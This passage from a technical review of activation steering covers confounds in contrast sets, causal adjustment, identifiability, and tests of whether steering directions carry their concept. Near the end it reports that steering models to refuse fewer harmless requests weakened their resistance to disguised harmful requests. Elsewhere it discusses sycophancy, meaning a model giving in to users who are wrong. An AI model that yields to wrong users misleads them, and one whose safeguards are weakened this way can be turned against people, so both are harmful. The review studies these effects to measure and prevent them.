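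Sharma and colleagues studied five kinds of request that models often refuse. For each, they contrasted prompts that told the model to comply with prompts that told it to follow safety policies, and found the two main directions in which the differences varied. They projected these directions out of the model's activations and measured the change in the log-odds of answering "REFUSE" rather than "COMPLY". Overlap ranges from 0 for perpendicular directions to 1 for identical ones.

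| Model | Average overlap | Change for the same kind of request | Change for other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.67 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.27 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.33 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

Removing random directions had effects at least 147 times smaller, so the links don't come from projecting out just any direction. Yet the side effects were nearly as large as the intended ones in all three models, regardless of overlap. Sharma and colleagues found that overlap helps predict strong side effects mainly when the removed directions are also close to those associated with refusal or compliance.

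This is weaker evidence against perpendicular directions than it seems. Sharma and colleagues measured overlap after removing the decision directions, but the directions they projected out during the intervention may still have contained them. The directions for two kinds of request may therefore share a decision component even if their measured overlap is low, and removing that component would affect both kinds. All five kinds also involve the same choice between refusing and complying, so we should expect some link between them. Repeating the intervention without the decision component would show how much of the side effect remains.

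*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reduces interference by fitting each trait's vector on activations that already contain the vectors for earlier traits. It does not require the directions to be perpendicular.

With this step, the method reached a chosen personality profile with little interference between traits, and without it the success rate fell significantly. The method added several vectors together to reach a full profile, so these results do not show that a single trait's vector leaves the other four traits unchanged.

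The ratings may also link the traits. A judge who reads a warm, talkative answer may score it as both extraverted and agreeable, whatever happened inside the model. To check this, researchers could have the judge rate human-written texts in which the traits vary independently. They could also prompt the model to be more extraverted, without steering it, and see whether agreeableness rises as much as it does under steering. If it does, the link probably comes from how the model represents the traits or how the judge scores them, and changing the angle between two vectors is unlikely to remove it.

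## Deciding which features count as confounds

To adjust a steering direction, researchers have to judge which features do not belong to the concept. Even methods that remove unnamed nuisance variation depend on this judgement, through the choice of reference texts. Measurements can show which features differ between texts with and without the concept, but researchers must decide which of those features lie outside the concept. That decision requires a definition of the concept, which the texts and activations do not supply.

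### What belongs to sycophancy

Suppose the sycophantic replies in a contrast set agree with the user more often, praise the user more, and are more polite than the other replies. A researcher could establish all three differences by counting, but whether each one is a confound depends on how they define sycophancy.

| Definition of sycophancy | Agreement | Praise | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
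| Giving in when the user wrongly objects | Part of the concept | Confound | Confound |
| Flattering the user | Confound | Part of the concept | Confound |
| Telling users whatever pleases them | Part of the concept | Part of the concept | Confound |

Fel and colleagues use a definition close to the one in the top row. After a model answers a factual multiple-choice question, the user insists that the answer is wrong. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model then changes its answer. It does not measure praise or politeness. As stated, the definition also counts cases in which the model corrects a real mistake, so a direction chosen to lower this rate could make a model less willing to accept valid corrections.

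Under this kind of definition, agreement is sycophantic only when the model gives in to a user who is wrong. If the users in a contrast set are always wrong, every agreement in it is also sycophantic, and subtracting the resulting direction could make the model contradict users who are right. Adding conversations with correct users would separate agreement from sycophancy, but a researcher without a written definition is unlikely to think of this.

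### Common causes, consequences and selection

The right adjustment also depends on how a feature came to be associated with the concept. Causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, distinguish three cases:

- **Common cause:** politeness ← source → length. Business letters are both politer and longer than forum posts.
- **Consequence:** politeness → courteous phrases → activation. A polite writer uses phrases such as "would you mind".
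- **Selection:** politeness → rating ← length. Readers give higher ratings to polite texts and to long ones, and someone uses the ratings to choose or group the texts.

Adjusting for a common cause is correct. If each source contains both polite and impolite texts, comparing letters with letters and posts with posts removes the length difference that comes from the source, along with the source's other effects, such as formality. *Generalised linear models for prognosis and intervention* (2019) gives a medical example. Tumour size influences both the decision to give chemotherapy and the risk of blood clots, so a study of how chemotherapy affects that risk should consider adjusting for tumour size. The paper also advises considering variables outside the dataset, since ignoring a confound does not remove its effect.

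Adjusting for a consequence of the concept can remove part of the concept itself. In the worked example, suppose s stands for courteous phrases instead of length, and 90% of the polite texts and 10% of the impolite ones contain them. The difference of means is still v_c + 0.8·v_s, and conditioning on s still gives v_c. That was the right answer when s was length, but v_c now represents only politeness expressed in ways other than courteous phrases, so conditioning has removed much of what the researcher wanted. This is called over-adjustment, and the researcher cannot detect it from the activations or labels.

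A feature on the path from a cause to its effect is a mediator. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, as an example. If gender influences which department people apply to, and the department influences their chance of admission, then department choice is a mediator, not a confounder. Some researchers may still want to remove a feature that the target concept causes. For example, someone who wants polite replies that are no longer than usual should hold length fixed even if politeness makes texts longer.

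Adjusting for a rating can create a confound that was not there before. Suppose that polite and impolite texts are long equally often, so the difference of means is exactly v_c, and that readers give a high rating to every text that is polite, long or both. A researcher notices that polite texts have higher ratings, takes the rating for a confound, and compares only texts with the same rating. Among the highly rated texts, half of the polite ones are long, but all of the impolite ones are, because a short impolite text would have a low rating. The comparison therefore gives

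v_c + (0.5 − 1)·v_s = v_c − 0.5·v_s

Statisticians call the rating a collider, because two arrows meet there. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* illustrates the effect with two unrelated diseases, either of which is enough for admission to hospital. Among hospital patients, having one disease makes the other less likely. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education research, gives a formula for linear relationships. If X and Z are independent causes of Y, predicting Z from X while controlling for Y gives X the coefficient

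−r_XY·r_ZY / (1 − r_XY²)

where r_XY and r_ZY are their correlations with Y, and all three variables have a variance of 1. If politeness and length each have a correlation of 0.6 with the rating, the false association is −0.56.

A researcher who collects only highly rated texts makes the same error even without adjusting for anything. In that case, adjusting for length corrects the error, because among long texts the difference between polite and impolite ones is v_c. An association alone does not show which variable to adjust for, so *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (2024) warns against adjusting for a variable before knowing whether its association comes from a common cause or a collider.

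Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Does Misclassifying Non-confounding Covariates as Confounders Affect the Causal Inference*, measured the effect of this misclassification in a simulation with 20,000 cases and a known causal diagram. They used eight methods to estimate a treatment's average effect, each time adjusting for the true confounders and one additional kind of variable. In steering, the concept would be the treatment and the activation the outcome.

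| Variable added to the true confounders | Error across the eight methods |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03–0.19 |
| Mediator | 0.12–0.58 |
| Consequence of the treatment that does not affect the outcome | 0.12–0.43 |
| Collider | 0.39–2.67 |

Adding the collider did the most harm for seven of the eight methods. The size of the harm depends on the strengths chosen for the simulation, but the results show that adjusting for every available feature is not a safe default.

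### When the concept and the confound always coincide

Even a correct diagram does not help if the contrast set has no counterexamples. Suppose that every polite text is long and every impolite text is short. Then s = c in every text, and the activations in the worked example are

h = c·v_c + c·v_s + noise = c·(v_c + v_s) + noise

The data now depend on v_c and v_s only through their sum. Replacing v_c with v_c + t and v_s with v_s − t, for any nonzero vector t, therefore leaves the distribution of activations and labels unchanged. A method that uses only these data must return the same direction before and after the replacement, but the concept vector has changed, so that direction cannot equal the concept vector in both cases.

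In the worked example, for instance, politeness has the vector (1, 0) and length has (0.6, 0.8), so their sum is (1.6, 0.8). Swapping the two vectors leaves the sum unchanged. A method that returns (1, 0) finds politeness in the original model but length in the swapped one. The two possible politeness vectors are 0.89 apart, so any single answer is wrong by at least half that distance, about 0.45, in one of the two models. This limit applies to covariance weighting, regression, robust averages and sparse dictionaries, and more texts of the same kind do not remove it.

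A few exceptions can change this. With m short polite texts and m long impolite ones, the standard error of each coordinate of the regression's steering direction is about σ/√(2m) and hardly depends on the number of ordinary texts. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.1, ten exceptions of each kind reduce the standard error to about 0.02.

### What breaks the tie

The counterexamples can come from outside the contrast set. In the Waterbirds test, where bird and background coincided in every training picture, Fel and colleagues estimated the background direction from 128 separate pictures with no labels for the type of bird. When they trained the whole vision model without penalizing reliance on that direction, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6%. With a penalty, it was between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty.

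For steering, pairs of texts that differ in length but not in politeness would give v_s, the length component of the steering vector. Subtracting it from the full vector, v_c + v_s, would leave v_c, the politeness component. The researcher would first have to suspect that length is a confound, and the change in length within the pairs would have to match the change in the contrast set.

Using varied sources requires less foresight. Suppose two sources give the directions

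d₁ = v_c + a₁·v_s and d₂ = v_c + a₂·v_s

with different imbalances a₁ and a₂. Their difference points along v_s, so it reveals the confound's direction without any length labels. The concept vector lies somewhere on the line through d₁ and d₂, but finding the exact point requires knowing the imbalances. If they are equal and opposite, v_c is the midpoint. If both sources have the same imbalance, d₁ and d₂ are identical and the second source adds nothing.

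A prior assumption can also separate the concept from the confound, but only if it is strong enough. Under perfect confounding, assuming that the two are perpendicular is not enough, because v_c can still be any point on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to v_c + v_s. If the researcher also knows the confound's direction, only one point remains, and orthogonal projection gives it.

### Vectors that outputs do not distinguish

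Other ambiguities arise when one tries to infer a steering direction from its effect on the outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many different vectors steer a model in the same way. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the next-token logits with respect to the activation. For a small push,

logits(h + α·v) ≈ logits(h) + α·Jv

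If Jv₀ = 0, then to this approximation, v plus any multiple of v₀ has the same effect as v.

The algebra is correct, but it does not show that such a v₀ exists. J has tens of thousands of rows, one per token, and a few thousand columns, one per activation coordinate. It can therefore have full rank, in which case only v₀ = 0 satisfies the equation. J also changes with the prompt, and the same v₀ would have to satisfy the equation for every prompt.

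Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that J has a low effective rank in practice. They estimated the inert part of the space from activations on 200 prompts. These activations varied noticeably in only 57–63 directions in Llama 3.1 8B and 116–139 in Qwen2.5 3B, but 200 centred activations cannot vary in more than 199 directions in any model. Pushing along a direction in which activations rarely vary may also affect the output strongly. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that these directions are the same as the inert ones.

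They also steered both models towards five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, with and without a random vector perpendicular to the steering vector. Classifier scores for the outputs differed on average by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 that the paper treats as negligible. In a further test, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to greater variance in the classifier scores, but the measure divides by the standard deviation, so greater variance alone would make the difference smaller.

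The logits are harder to reconcile with the theory. Adding a random vector as long as the steering vector changed the logits 54–105% as much as steering did. For a vector with Jv₀ = 0, the change should be close to zero. Replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the logits even more, a result Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise. A larger change would be expected even if no direction were inert, because replacement removes one effect and adds another. If the two effects are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives the reported distances to within 15%.

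The experiments therefore show that very different changes to the logits can receive similar scores from a classifier for one trait, not that most perpendicular directions are inert. In the worked example, a politeness score that ignores length would be the same for v_c, v_c + 0.8·v_s and v_c − 0.46·v_s, and only a separate measurement of length would distinguish them. Unlike an inert component, which would be harmless in steering, a confound changes outputs that the researcher may not have measured.

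### Sparse shift autoencoders

When a dictionary of features allows several decompositions, as in Steering Vector Dissection, we need conditions under which only one is possible. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, prove uniqueness under such conditions without using concept labels. Their method takes pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts but not in every concept. A linear encoder turns the difference between the two activations into a list of concept changes, and a linear decoder rebuilds the difference from that list. Training minimises the reconstruction error while limiting the average number of nonzero changes.

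The proof requires the following:

1. Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
2. The directions of the concepts that vary are linearly independent.
3. The changes between texts span all of these concepts.
4. For every concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include, between them, changes in all the others. The sizes of the changes also vary continuously, with no fixed ratio between concepts.

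Under the first three conditions, the decoder recovers the right subspace, but each learned direction can still mix all the concepts. The fourth condition rules out mixtures if the method has one latent for each varying concept and the limit on the average number of nonzero changes equals the true average. Any mixture would then push the average above the limit. Each latent's direction therefore corresponds to a single concept, although its scale and the order of the latents remain undetermined.

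With three concepts, pairs that change each combination of two are enough, so no pair has to isolate a single concept. With only politeness and length, the fourth condition requires some pairs that differ only in politeness and others that differ only in length, and neither kind exists when the two are perfectly confounded.

The worked example contains counterexamples but still fails the condition, because its concepts are either 0 or 1 and so change by fixed amounts. For random pairs from a pool with equal numbers of polite and impolite texts, the table lists the number of terms needed to describe the difference between the two texts. It compares the true directions, v_c and v_s, with a set that replaces v_c with the confounded direction v_c + v_s.

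| What differs between the two texts | Share of pairs | Terms using v_c and v_s | Terms using v_c + v_s and v_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 41% | 0 | 0 |
| Politeness only | 9% | 1 | 2 |
| Length only | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| Both, with the polite text longer | 40.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Both, with the polite text shorter | 0.5% | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The confounded description needs fewer terms because most changes involve both features. It satisfies the limit of 1.00, so the method could return it. If politeness and length changed by continuously varying amounts, pairs that differ in both would need two terms under either description. The confounded description would then average 1.09 terms and exceed the limit. Sparsity therefore helps with graded features but can merge features that are either present or absent.

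Joshi and colleagues tested the method on final-layer activations from Gemma 2 2B. They matched latents to labelled concepts and averaged the correlations, so a score of 1 means a perfect match.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Ordinary SAEs | Linear probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.50–0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.52–0.63 | 1.00 |
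| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.90 |

The large advantage in the top row comes from a dataset of single-word pairs that each differ in one concept. Someone whose contrast set is badly confounded won't have such pairs. On the more realistic datasets, the advantage over ordinary SAEs was smaller, and a probe with labels did better.

The experiments also depart from the theory. They use many more latents than there are known concepts, and they limit the sum of the absolute changes instead of the number of changes. In the one test on generated text, which counted male and female pronouns, the researchers used gender labels to choose the latent.

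### An automated search in chest X-rays

Fel and colleagues tried to automate both finding and judging candidate confounds. Their classifier had to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a chest drain, which is visible in the X-ray. The training set contained 576 patients with both a pneumothorax and a drain, and 576 with neither, so a classifier could succeed by detecting only the drains.

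The drain is a confound because the classifier is meant for diagnosis, and a classifier that recognises only treated patients is of little use for that. Based on the causal diagram alone, one might leave the drain in, since it is a consequence of the condition.

The search had four steps:

1. The researchers trained an SAE with 12,288 latents on the activations of a frozen X-ray model and kept the 120 latents that best separated images with and without a pneumothorax.
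2. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, described what each latent highlighted and scored it from 0 to 10. One prompt asked whether it marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. Another asked whether it marked something other than evidence of a pneumothorax.
3. The latents with scores of at least 8 served to rank 600 further images. There were 24 such latents for the tube prompt and 38 for the general one, which also picked out heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders.
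4. Within each diagnosis, the researchers paired the highest-ranked images with the lowest-ranked ones. The average difference between the pairs gave a direction, and the main ways in which the differences varied gave additional ones.

The ranking in the first step finds features that differ between the groups, but it does not distinguish the drain from the disease because the two occur together in the training set. The language model distinguished them using its general knowledge of X-rays.

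The researchers then penalised the classifier for relying on the directions they had found. Ordinary training reached 33.3% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of disease and drain, while training on balanced data reached 56.0%. Some of the penalties matched or exceeded the balanced result when they used several directions from either prompt. The direction computed from drain labels also lay almost entirely within the span of the set of eight directions, keeping 98% of its length when projected onto it.

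The researchers did not use drain labels to rank or pair the 600 images, but they had used them to choose the images, with 150 for each combination of disease and drain, and to select the penalty settings. Even the general prompt included an instruction to look for medical equipment. Each combination had 25 test patients, so one patient changes its accuracy by four percentage points, and small differences from the balanced result may be due to chance.

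Automated descriptions were much less informative about sycophancy. Fel and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction for sycophancy at every layer of the language model OLMo 3 7B. Another language model described the tokens that most activated each direction, without being told what the direction was for. Most descriptions mentioned formatting, boilerplate or the boundaries of a text, and only those from the first eight layers mentioned stance or agreement. Yet penalising reliance on the sycophancy direction during preference training largely prevented the usual rise in sycophancy. Someone who trusted the descriptions might have discarded a useful direction as a formatting artefact.

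### How much of the decision can be automated

On an optimistic reading, these results make the task manageable. A search can list far more candidates than a person would think of, and a language model can use its general knowledge to identify many artefacts. Where its classification is uncertain, researchers can write counterexamples, and the worked example suggests that even a few help a lot.

The X-ray search may have succeeded because people had already made the hardest decisions. They knew that drains were the problem, had balanced images and told the model what sort of feature to look for. Medicine also has an accepted distinction between a disease and its treatment, whereas sycophancy has no equally settled definition, so a language model that labels praise as spurious may only be reflecting how that model uses the term. The evidence so far supports using automated searches to suggest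 candidate confounds more than using them to replace the researcher's definition.

A decisive test would use text contrast sets with several planted confounds and a written definition of the concept. The search would be given the contrast set and the definition, but no confound labels or balanced texts. Some differences between the groups should be part of the concept as defined, so that the test can count both missed confounds and parts of the concept wrongly marked for removal. The test should then repeat the search with a different definition. For example, if sycophancy is first defined as giving in to the user and then as flattering the user, the judge should stop listing praise as a confound but continue to list politeness. Some contrast sets should also include a feature that perfectly separates the groups but that the definition neither includes nor excludes. The judge should then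 ask for counterexamples or a more precise definition, and a confident verdict would show that it was relying on its own assumptions.

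## Tests of whether the adjusted direction carries the concept

Suppose a researcher decides that length is a confound for politeness and adjusts the steering direction to correct for it. A direction that represents only length can still separate polite texts from impolite ones, and steering with it can still raise a politeness score, so neither result shows that the adjustment worked. A convincing test needs texts in which politeness and length vary independently.

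### What a confound can achieve

In the worked example's contrast set, 90% of the polite texts and 10% of the impolite ones are long. The rule "long means polite" is therefore right 90% of the time, both on this set and on held-out texts from the same source.

Steering tests have the same problem. Suppose a test measures whether steering makes a polite reply more probable relative to an impolite one, with both drawn at random from that source. The polite reply is longer in 81% of such pairs, equally long in 18% and shorter in 1%. Adding the pure length direction v_s makes long replies more probable, so it favours the polite reply in the 81% and the impolite one in the 1%. If long replies were equally common in both groups, say half of each, the two shares would be 25% each and the average gain would vanish.

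### A preference for one label

Yuan and Vlachos studied a real case of this in August 2026. They had Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, classify whether one statement follows from another ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). The model answered "entailment" almost every time. It correctly labeled "Bob is a friend of Alice" as following from "Alice is a friend of Bob", but it also labeled "Alice is married to Alice" as following from "Alice is married to Bob". In one test set it missed all 4,957 contradictions.

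To correct this, they subtracted the mean activation of failed answers from that of successful ones at layer 13 of 16, scaled the difference to length 1, and added it with a strength of 1.5. According to an appendix, both groups contained only contradiction questions, so every success ended in the word "contradiction" and every failure in "entailment". This corresponds to q = 1 in the formula for answer letters, (2q − 1)·a, so the vector contains the whole shift between the two labels. Elsewhere the paper describes groups that mix both kinds of question, but the label coincides with success or failure there too.

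When they steered only on contradiction questions, accuracy rose to 100% with no side effects on other questions. It could not have had any, because they did not add the vector there. Their cross-rule transfer test drops this restriction:

1. Find related kinds of question with the same answer labels that the unsteered model answers with at least 95% accuracy.
2. Add the vector on all of these questions.
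3. Measure the loss of accuracy and count the errors that consist of the target label.
4. If accuracy stays at 95% or above, classify the intervention as a repair of the model's reasoning. If it falls and most errors are the target label, classify it as a label preference.

Accuracy on 500 entailment questions fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model answered "contradiction" in all 298 errors. A vector from principal component analysis lowered accuracy to 44.2%. A vector built from the model's failures on a subset of MNLI, a dataset of more natural sentences, lowered accuracy on that subset to 35.4%.

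The position of the intervention also suggests that the vector acts on the label. Adding the vector only where the model writes its label restored full accuracy on contradictions, while adding it only during the preceding reasoning restored none. On three other reasoning benchmarks, steering changed the answers from all "entailment" to all "contradiction". Accuracy fell from 71% to 29% on one and from 54% to 46% on another, and stayed at 50% on the third. Adding a constant to the "contradiction" logit gave the same three accuracies, but so would any method that makes every answer "contradiction".

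As a control, Yuan and Vlachos shuffled the success and failure labels at random, and the resulting vector again scored 100% on contradictions. They attribute this to the confound, but it could also have arisen by chance. A random split should leave only a small difference between the group means, and this difference tends to lie along directions in which activations vary a lot, which here probably include the label direction. Scaling the difference to length 1 makes it as strong as the original vector, and chance determines whether it points towards "contradiction" or "entailment". A shuffle control should therefore use many shuffles and report the vectors' lengths before scaling.

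A vector that only shifts the model's preference between labels can also pass the cross-rule transfer test if the shift is the right size. Suppose the model's logit for "entailment" exceeds its logit for "contradiction" by 5 on entailment questions and by 1 on contradiction questions, so it always answers "entailment". Lowering this difference by 3 makes every answer correct, while lowering it by 6 makes every answer "contradiction". The paper is inconsistent about whether something like this happened with weaker steering. According to the main text, no strength restored the contradiction answers without destroying the entailment answers, but a table lists 100% accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0. The evidence for the collapse is therefore clear only at 1.5, and passing at a lower strength would not have shown that the model reasoned better. A vector with no effect would also pass, so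 the test is useful only if the vector also improves results on the target questions.

Yuan and Vlachos propose three adjustments but report no results for any of them, so it is unknown whether they help:

- **Balancing the classes** would require failures in which the model wrongly answers "contradiction". Without steering, it did so on only 2 of the 500 entailment questions, so the direction would be very noisy.
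- **Projecting the vector away from the output directions of the two labels** would cancel its direct effect on their logits, but the remaining layers could recreate that effect.
- **Swapping the labels in part of the data** seems the most promising. It would counterbalance the labels, provided the model can follow the swapped definitions.

Renaming the labels is not enough. With "Yes" and "No" or "A" and "B" as labels, the model still missed every contradiction, and each label still stood for only one outcome. Yuan and Vlachos did not measure the cosine between the vector and the labels' output directions, although they recommend this check in their checklist.

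### Separate data, equal pushes and control directions

Test results also depend on how researchers choose the layer and steering strength. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, audited this in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They built directions for concepts such as Paris by subtracting the mean activation of neutral sentences from that of sentences about the concept. They measured how much steering raised the log-probability of target words such as "Paris" and "Eiffel" relative to words for a control concept such as Tokyo.

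With a fixed layer, a fixed raw strength and a measure based on the first token only, steering seemed to work better in larger models. But the raw vector's length was anywhere from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, depending on the model, so the models did not receive comparable pushes. Wu and colleagues therefore set four requirements:

- **Separate data.** They chose the layer and strength on some of 24 concepts and measured the effect on the others.
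- **Matched injection size.** They replaced h with h + c·‖h‖·d̂, where d̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, so that c gives the push as a fraction of the activation's length.
- **Control directions.** The target's direction had to favour the target's words, the control concept's direction had to reverse the effect, and random directions had to do neither.
- **Null results.** They compared each effect with what shuffled labels or invented concepts produce, and gave confidence intervals.

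They applied the relevant requirements to three other reported phenomena as well. The table shows which claims survived.

| Claim | Result under the controls |
|---|---|
| Adding a concept's direction favours that concept | Held in models of every size |
| Steering works better in larger models | No detectable trend across five Qwen3 models |
| A linear probe can read a city's location | Held in all 17 models |
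| Neurons for numbers respond more and more as the number grows | Depended on how one selects the neurons |
| Chinese and English each depend on their own neurons | Held for Chinese in all 17 models and for English in 5, but another way of ranking neurons reversed the pattern |

The lack of a trend with model size is weaker evidence than the surviving effects. In the Qwen3 models, the effect rose by 0.31 for every doubling in size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so a moderate increase remains possible. The choice of layer and strength clearly mattered. At one hand-picked setting, between 25% and 88% of concepts passed, depending on the model, compared with 71–100% when settings were chosen on separate concepts.

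These controls make comparisons fair, but they don't detect a confound. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with v_s, so adding it shows the effect of a push of a given size but not the effect of pushing towards length. Adding the suspected confound's direction at the same strength is a better control for this purpose.

The measure can also miss a confound. A direction could pass by making the word "Paris" more probable without affecting anything else related to the city, much like the vector that made Llama write "contradiction". Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they still need tests that omit the concept's name and tests that don't rely on word counts.

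### Measuring other behaviours

A confound may affect behaviour that a politeness score does not cover. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* therefore measures 67 behaviours each time it steers one of them, in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5 7B. For each steering direction, the researchers did the following:

1. They found the widest range of strengths at which the text did not degenerate.
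2. They generated four replies at each of five strengths within that range, for 96 prompts covering coding, emotional support, borderline requests and other settings. This gave 1,920 replies per direction.
3. A separate language model rated every reply for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
4. For every prompt and behaviour, they fitted a straight line to the ratings as a function of strength. They averaged the slopes over the prompts and multiplied the average by the width of the range, which gives the total change in the rating.

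Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median size of a significant side effect was 0.20–0.25 points. In a small control, random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, so steering in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the side effects. Among the pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign. In the smaller Gemma model, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

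A single pattern, ranging from terse to elaborate replies, explained about 64% of the variance in the effects, while response length accounted for at most 19% of the effects. A direction can therefore add explanations or examples without changing the word count, so a test for length should also measure elaboration. The results do not show how much of this pattern comes from confounds in the contrast sets and how much from links between behaviours within the models.

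The researchers also tried to predict side effects without steering. They fitted a matrix W that predicts a later layer's activations from those at the steering layer, and a linear probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast for a steering vector v is

r·(Wv)

The forecast has the same form as g·v, the product of a behaviour's gradient and the steering vector, with Wᵀr as an estimate of g. For the strongest tenth of predicted effects, the forecast had the correct sign in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27–0.39, compared with 0.14–0.28 for the cosine between steering directions.

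Such a forecast can suggest which behaviours to measure but cannot replace measuring them. The researchers fitted the probes to ordinary text, where politeness and length may occur together, so a probe can contain the same confound as the steering direction. The ratings are also uncertain. A second language model ranked the replies similarly, but a human rater's ranking met the researchers' standard of agreement for only 4 of 15 behaviours.

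### Inputs unlike the contrast set

Even a broad set of measurements may miss a side effect that appears only on unfamiliar inputs. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity, meaning that steering changes only the intended behaviour. Steering has general specificity if it preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, control specificity if it preserves closely related behaviour that should stay the same, and robust specificity if it still preserves that related behaviour when the inputs change.

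Researchers used five methods to steer four models toward refusing fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous. Most methods reduced these mistaken refusals. The models mostly kept their fluency, general knowledge and mathematical ability, and they still refused most plainly harmful requests. But steering generally made all four models less safe against harmful requests disguised to get around safety training.

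Safety fell even when the methods explicitly protected correct refusals. Goyal and Daumé added examples of correct refusals to the data for four of the five methods. The fifth, a form of orthogonal projection, removes the direction for correct refusals from the direction for mistaken ones. In some models it reduced safety less than most of the others, but it still reduced it.

One possible reason is that disguised harmful requests lay closer to harmless ones in activation space than plain harmful requests did, so a direction that makes the model answer harmless requests may affect the disguised ones too. The choice of settings may also have contributed, since Goyal and Daumé selected the strength and position that best separated harmless requests from familiar kinds of harmful ones. Similarly, if longer emails and longer chat replies shift activations in different directions, a politeness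 direction adjusted using emails may leave email length unchanged but still lengthen chat replies.

### Agreement among difference vectors

One diagnostic that needs no generated text is the agreement between the pair differences and the steering direction, which Braun linked to reliable steering. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested it on 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Depending on the model, agreement had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.82 with the strength of steering. A signal-to-noise ratio did slightly better overall, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.82:

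‖d‖² / (tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀)

Here Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the covariances of the texts with and without the concept, and tr sums the variances over all dimensions. Both measures still correlated with steering after Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for differences between datasets or between layers.

They also generated artificial activations with a known concept direction. The agreement and the signal-to-noise ratio had rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.91 with the cosine between the difference of means and the true direction. However, the simulation drew all other features from the same distribution in both groups, so it contained no systematic confound and shows that the measures detect random error in the direction. A confound has a different effect, as the random pairing of polite and impolite texts in the worked example shows.

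| Long texts among the polite and impolite | Agreement, before noise | Signal-to-noise ratio | Cosine of d with v_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.84 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.97 | 11.8 | 0.92 |
| 100% and 0% | 1.00 | 80 | 0.89 |

Both measures are lowest for the balanced contrast set, where the direction is exactly right, and highest under perfect confounding. This is because length acts as noise in balanced data but adds to the signal when it is consistently confounded with the concept.

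The correlation with steering does not resolve this, because Bhattarai and Alhanai tested each direction on the other half of the dataset it came from. They randomised the answer letters, but a confound in the content of the answers could still raise both the agreement and the measured effect of steering. Low agreement is a sign that a direction may be unreliable. High agreement is better evidence that the directions carry the concept if they come from sources with different confounds, such as one in which polite texts are longer and one in which they are shorter.

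### A test for politeness and length

The following protocol tests whether a direction adjusted for length really steers towards politeness alone.

1. **Define the concept.** Write down that politeness means considerate wording and that any change in length counts as an error.
2. **Separate the data.** Use one set of texts to estimate the directions, another set of prompts to choose the layer and strength, and a third for the final test. The final prompts should come from new sources and include open questions, requests for a one-sentence answer, requests for a long answer, and messages from angry users.
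3. **Prepare the comparisons.** Besides the adjusted direction, compute the unadjusted one, a length direction from texts balanced for politeness, and about 20 random directions. Give them all the same length relative to the activations.
4. **Check the judge.** Have it rate human-written texts in which politeness and length vary independently. If it gives long texts higher ratings, have it rate single sentences from the replies instead.
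5. **Steer and measure.** Keep the chosen layer fixed and use several strengths around the chosen one. Record the politeness, word count, elaboration and coherence of every reply, and whether factual answers remain correct.

It helps to express the changes in the units of the worked example, where the predicted change in length per unit of politeness is 0.8 units for the unadjusted direction and −0.6 for the fully projected one.

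The researcher should set a tolerance in advance, such as 0.1 units of length in either direction, and check whether the confidence interval for the mean change in length falls within it, because a change that is not statistically significant could still be large. If the change has a standard deviation of 0.5 units across prompts, 400 prompts give a 95% interval of about ±0.05 around the mean. With 100 prompts the interval is about ±0.10, which fits within the tolerance only if the measured mean change is almost exactly zero.

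The direction passes on length if the whole interval lies within the tolerance, both on average and for each type of prompt. The researcher should also check whether individual replies change length in opposite directions, since those changes can cancel out in the average. If the interval crosses a limit of the tolerance, the researcher needs to test more prompts. If the pure length direction raises the politeness rating about as much as the adjusted direction does, the rating is not measuring politeness alone, and the researcher has to repeat the test with a better rating. A pass rules out only length as a confound, so the direction may still carry others that nobody has thought of.

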